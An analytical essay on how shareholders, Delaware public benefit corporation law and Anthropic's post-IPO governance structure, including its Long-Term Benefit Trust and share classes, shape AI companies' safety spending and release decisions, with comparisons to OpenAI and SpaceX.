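BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run many of the world's index funds and together hold about a fifth of a typical large American company. Their votes have come to show less concern about an AI disaster, although the diversified-owner theory suggests that they should worry about one more than most.

BlackRock supported nearly half of the environmental and social proposals it voted on in the year to June 2021, but about 4% in the year to June 2024. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 such proposals at American companies in the 2024 season. Both said many proposals were too prescriptive or asked for information companies already published. They also faced political pressure, including a lawsuit by Texas and other states that accused them of using their holdings to reduce coal production.

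In February 2025, SEC staff warned that large investors could lose the right to file a simplified ownership report if they pressed managers to adopt a policy and threatened to vote against directors who refused. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while studying the guidance. An asset manager can still ask about a safety budget, but now has a reason not to make demands.

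The retreat makes it harder for any AI proposal to win, but it doesn't fully explain the recent fall in support. Most of the retreat had happened by December 2024, when Microsoft's proposal on AI data still got 36% support. Different advice from proxy advisers and better disclosure by Microsoft may have contributed to the drop a year later.

### What companies did after the votes

After a shareholder proposal fails, companies often do part of what its sponsor wanted, but the timing seldom shows that the vote was the cause. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after 21% of votes supported Arjuna's proposal. But it had promised the US government such a report in July 2023, and its board cited that promise as a reason to vote against the proposal, according to GeekWire. Apple published principles for responsible AI in June 2024, less than four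 months after its own vote. It was introducing its language models at the time, so it might well have published the principles without any proposal.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* argues that the proposal on audit committee oversight was the only one that might have influenced the company, because Alphabet created its risk and compliance committee before the vote. The settlement of the derivative suit better explains the committee, since it required Alphabet to create one regardless of any shareholder proposal about AI.

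Repeated shareholder votes have kept human rights in front of Microsoft's board, though most of the pressure came from journalists. In December 2025, a proposal for a report on whether the company's checks prevent customers from misusing its technology failed with 26.3% support. The sponsors have resubmitted it for the December 2026 meeting, with a specific request about AI and cloud services. Together they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million a year earlier. In June 2026, Microsoft published a summary of its review of how the Israeli military used its services. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, Microsoft began that review only after press reports of misuse, and the summary left out the review's methods and specific findings.

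Shareholder proposals look more effective in academic studies than in these cases. In a 2016 paper, Jody Grewal, George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon examined 2,665 proposals on environmental, social and governance issues and found that companies tended to improve on the issue raised, even though hardly any of the proposals won a majority. Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan reported in 2021 that companies facing environmental proposals disclosed more about their climate risks, particularly when the proposals came from institutional investors.

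Sponsors don't choose companies at random, though. They may pick those already under public pressure to change, which would make the proposals look more effective than they are. They also withdraw some proposals after a company makes concessions, so counting votes misses part of the proposals' influence. Neither study measured research budgets, and publishing a report or improving a rating costs much less than hiring a safety team.

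### Investors who want lower costs

Investors have also pushed technology companies to spend less without filing shareholder proposals. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter urging Meta to cut staff costs by 20%, reduce capital spending by at least $5 billion a year, and limit spending on the metaverse, its virtual-reality project, to $5 billion a year. About two weeks later, Meta announced that it would lay off 11,000 people. In November 2022 the hedge fund TCI, which had a stake of about $6 billion in Alphabet, told the company that it employed too many people and should sharply reduce losses at Waymo, its self-driving car business. Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts two months later.

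Like the sponsors of AI proposals, these investors could not outvote the founders, and their letters may have changed little. Meta's shares had already lost more than half their value that year, and most large technology companies were cutting jobs. But a falling share price, unlike a low vote for a report on AI, reduces the founders' own wealth and the value of the shares they use to pay employees.

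Cost cutting can eliminate safety jobs even when investors don't mention safety staff. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 layoffs in early 2023. Arjuna's proposal later that year cited employees who feared that the company no longer had a team dedicated to applying its AI principles to product design.

Investors now question far larger sums. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose 74% in 2025, to $91.4 billion, while its spending on share buybacks fell 27%. If investors persuaded a company to buy fewer chips, its safety team would probably find it even harder to get compute.

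## Anthropic as a listed public benefit corporation

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company raised more than $100 billion from the offering and a private share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed their second day at $88.91, 7% above the offer price. That doesn't suggest a severe discount, although nobody can observe what the company would be worth as an ordinary corporation.

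### What Delaware law requires

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial returns, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

The law doesn't specify how much weight each of these interests gets. A balancing decision by informed, disinterested directors is lawful unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. If Anthropic had a research budget of $10 billion, its board could spend 3% or 30% of it on safety and defend either choice. The board could also approve the earlier alignment project, which costs 10 and returns only 6 to the company, and openly justify it by the benefit to outsiders. An ordinary company's board would need a business reason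 to approve the same project.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Individually or together, they must hold 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. At $88.91 a share, $2 million is about 22,500 Anthropic shares. By comparison, a SpaceX shareholder needs roughly $53 billion of stock to bring a derivative suit. Winning would still be difficult. Unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty, so directors would seldom have to pay damages.

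The people who are supposed to benefit can't sue under this duty. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's purpose or conduct affects that person. If someone used Claude to shut down a town's power supply, residents might sue Anthropic for negligence, but they couldn't sue its directors for giving safety too little weight. Allowing such suits would let almost anyone challenge the decisions of a company whose purpose is to benefit humanity, but barring them leaves enforcement to investors, who may want less spending on safety.

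Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the law lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Anthropic set up the trust to give directors a reason to use that freedom.

### The Public Benefit Report

A Delaware public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, the facts relevant to those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The law doesn't require an outside audit or a figure for safety spending.

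These rules limit how much Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report can prove about its performance. A company could truthfully list many tests and published papers while the share of its research budget spent on safety fell. It could also choose its standards after seeing which results looked good. A stronger test would use the same measure every year, set a target in advance, and have an outsider check the result.

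Anthropic's figure for safety's share of research compute, 6%, is more useful for this purpose because investors can compare it with later figures, but it comes with no target. As with the prospectus, investors might sue over a false figure in a Public Benefit Report, but they are unlikely to sue over a vague claim.

### Who controls the company

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) centers on who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The company has five classes of shares (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*; thezvi).

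| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | None, with legal exceptions | Yes |
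| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters | No |

The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so four of them can control 50.1% of the votes. Financial Express reports that each founder has another 1.6% through personal holdings, which gives the seven about 61% if they vote together. If they opposed a proposal asking Anthropic to publish its safety budget, it would fail with about 39% of the votes even if every other shareholder supported it.

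The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust could at first elect only one of five directors, and gained the right to elect more as time passed or the company raised money. Anthropic also had to give the trustees advance notice of certain important decisions.

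According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI research, so they probably depend on Anthropic's staff and outside experts to interpret the company's safety tests.

Google, Amazon and other partners have little voting power but considerable influence as suppliers. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the further financing Anthropic could request from it to $10 billion. Anthropic must also pay for much of its reserved compute whether or not it uses it. These contracts make a long delay expensive even if no shareholder can vote against it.

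### How the founders can remove the trust

For years, outsiders didn't know exactly how shareholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the terms were secret and that the trust might be unable to do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a large enough majority of investors could still end the trust and remove its directors.

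The rule had changed by the time of the listing. NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so outside investors can't dissolve it if even one founder objects. One of the founders, Christopher Olah, leads Anthropic's interpretability research.

thezvi concludes that employees and the founders can together overrule the trust, and that the employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who have pledged the most would therefore have the most say. They wouldn't profit personally from a higher price for those shares, though they might want their charities to.

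The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. Until then, if only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes.

After the founders' special share disappears, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so investors will need longer to replace them. The trust would then have the most power in the company. thezvi doubts that this would do much for safety, because the trust seems to him to be focused on good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

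### Delaying a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn $1.5 billion a month, and its safety team wants two more months of tests. The delay would cost $3 billion. The team expects the tests to reduce the chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The disaster would wipe out Anthropic's value of about $1 trillion and do another $4 trillion of damage that the company couldn't pay for. (All the figures except the company's approximate value are invented.)

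| Effect of the delay | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Profit lost | −$3 billion |
| Loss to shareholders avoided | +$2 billion |
| Damage to others avoided | +$8 billion |
| Total | +$7 billion |

The delay costs shareholders $1 billion but benefits others by $8 billion, a net gain to society of $7 billion. The balancing duty lets the board count the benefit to others but doesn't require the board to delay.

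If the founders and the trust's directors both want the tests, Anthropic delays the model's release to run them. Public shareholders can sell their stock, but they don't vote on releases. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue, but would probably lose if the directors had read the safety team's analysis and discussed it.

The four directors chosen by the trust can outvote the other three if Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release the model and they don't. Gioino reports that some board decisions need more than a simple majority, so four votes might not be enough if this were one of them. The board could dismiss Amodei if he refused to comply. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust couldn't dismiss him itself, because it acts only by choosing and removing directors.

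The founders could respond by trying to dissolve the trust. All seven would have to agree, and a shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks to arrange, so the tests might finish before the vote. The threat of dissolution could still make the trust's directors more cautious about ordering another delay.

If the founders and the trust's directors all want to release the model, nobody else inside the company can stop them. The structure protects the tests only if at least one of the two groups wants the tests and is willing to fight for them.

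The stock market adds pressure that doesn't depend on votes. The lost profit is only 0.3% of Anthropic's value, but investors might take a delay as a sign of deeper trouble. Each founder owns more than $20 billion of stock, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $2 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so most of that money would otherwise have gone to causes they support.

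In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after tests revealed powerful hacking abilities, and in June it released a related model with more safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the trust and the founders agreed on the delay, but they believed at the time that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. The case doesn't show what happens when they disagree or when a rival is about to overtake Anthropic.

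### Guardians who can overrule investors

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, criticise companies that give people appointed to protect a mission power over investors. They call the danger of this arrangement "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let a group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors.

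In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings. Gioino recounts that Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the next few months, though Unilever was also facing rising costs. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes, and it later separated from its ice cream business.

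Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Its nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Fried argues that the dismissal probably made OpenAI less safe, because safety-minded directors and researchers left. But three companies are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had not acted.

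Fried preferred Anthropic's structure because investors could end the trust, which would discourage trustees from going too far. That argument is weaker now that investors need every founder's consent to end it. The trustees have less reason to worry about investors and more reason to keep the founders' support.

Roberto Tallarita, also at Harvard Law School, worries about safety rather than investors' money. He told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model, the founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its power. Employees together own an estimated $232 billion of stock, which would lose value if a safety decision hurt profits.

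Anthropic argues that its founders will use their votes for the mission. In the prospectus, it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says that safety and capability reinforce each other. It also warned investors that its choices might conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. That warning should help the board defend safety spending, because shareholders can hardly claim that the company hid this risk.

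TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI dismissed Altman, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried customers and investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that a similar crisis was possible there.

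Anthropic's structure probably protects a steady research budget better than it protects a long delay. A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would use about 0.1% of the company's value annually, and all seven founders seem very unlikely to agree to dissolve the trust to save that much. A delay that let OpenAI take Anthropic's largest customers would put the founders, the employees and the trust under far more pressure.

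### Promises to slow down

At the listing ceremony, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and would stay under human control. He said the company wouldn't bend to business or political pressure.

Nine months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

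Amodei's promise has no such condition. Anthropic can reasonably argue that pausing alone might let a less careful developer take the lead. But this reasoning makes its commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut tests short. A speech is also easier to abandon than a written policy, and Anthropic has already rewritten its policy.

Anthropic has accepted business losses for its principles before. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. The refusal is better evidence of its commitment than public statements are, but the company had no public shareholders at the time, and the dispute was about how customers used its models rather than how long it tested them.

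The change could increase safety spending in one respect, because a company that won't pause on its own has to test faster and may need more testers and compute. A November METR assessment cited by NPR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. If so, two months of testing must now cover roughly twice as much new ability as it once did.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

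OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all of the company's directors. OpenAI filed preliminary listing documents in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans to list, so a listing looks unlikely before 2027.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary corporation |
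| Who chooses the directors | Trust (four) and founders (three) | Foundation | Elon Musk |
| How the board weighs safety | Balances it against returns | Considers only the mission | Has ordinary business discretion |
| Public officials overseeing the mission | None specifically | Two state attorneys general | None specifically |

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage over OpenAI because they supervise charities. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* describes the conditions they set for its restructuring. Under those conditions, the board may consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee can require precautions and stop a model's release.

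As written, OpenAI's rule is stronger than Anthropic's. In the example of the delayed model, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $3 billion of lost profit, while Anthropic's could decide that it outweighed the danger. Attorneys general also answer to the public, unlike an investor with $2 million of stock. But the attorneys general didn't set a minimum budget for safety research, and a board that must ignore profits when deciding on safety can still decide that a model is safe enough.

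Fried doubts that the Foundation is truly separate, since nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the conditions if investors objected to them before a listing.

SpaceX has no stated public benefit to balance against profit, and Musk controls the votes, so xAI's safety budget is largely up to him. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status in 2024.

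Anthropic could also give up its public benefit status. Delaware law requires only the board's approval and a majority of the shareholder votes, unless the company's charter sets a higher bar. The founders can supply the votes, but directors appointed by the trust hold a majority on the board and could refuse, so the trust protects the company's legal form as well as being protected by it.

### What happens to research after a listing

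In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein studied how going public affects research by comparing companies that listed with companies that applied to list but withdrew. His sample included nearly 2,000 companies that applied between 1985 and 2003. He limited it to applicants because companies that list differ from those that stay private, which would make a simple comparison misleading.

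Even these groups might differ, because a company with poor prospects may be more likely to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each company applied. When the market fell, more companies withdrew, for reasons that had little to do with their own research. In simplified form, he estimated two equations:

chance of listingᵢ = a + b × Nasdaq returnᵢ

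research qualityᵢ = c + β × predicted chance of listingᵢ

The first predicts from the market alone whether company i will list. The second uses that prediction to estimate β, the effect of listing on the quality of the company's research. Bernstein measured quality by how often later patents cited the company's patents.

Listing reduced citations per patent by about 40% in the following years, while the number of patents didn't clearly change. Inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. Listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more patented technology from others. They kept doing research, but less of their original work came from inside the company.

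Most of these companies were far smaller than Anthropic, and alignment researchers usually publish papers instead of filing patents. The study also doesn't separate safety research from other kinds. It still suggests a risk for exploratory safety research, which is closer to the novel work that declined than to routine testing.

Bernstein found a smaller decline when the chief executive also chaired the board, perhaps because such executives worried less about losing their jobs over a bad quarter. Anthropic's founders are even more secure, because outside shareholders can't vote out Dario Amodei, the chief executive, or his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. If shareholder pressure caused much of the decline Bernstein measured, founder control should lead to a smaller decline.

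Founder control does less to retain researchers who have become rich. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and some may now leave to start companies, fund charities or retire. Safety researchers who move to a university or nonprofit can keep publishing, so society might lose little of their theoretical work, but they would usually lose access to Anthropic's unreleased models.
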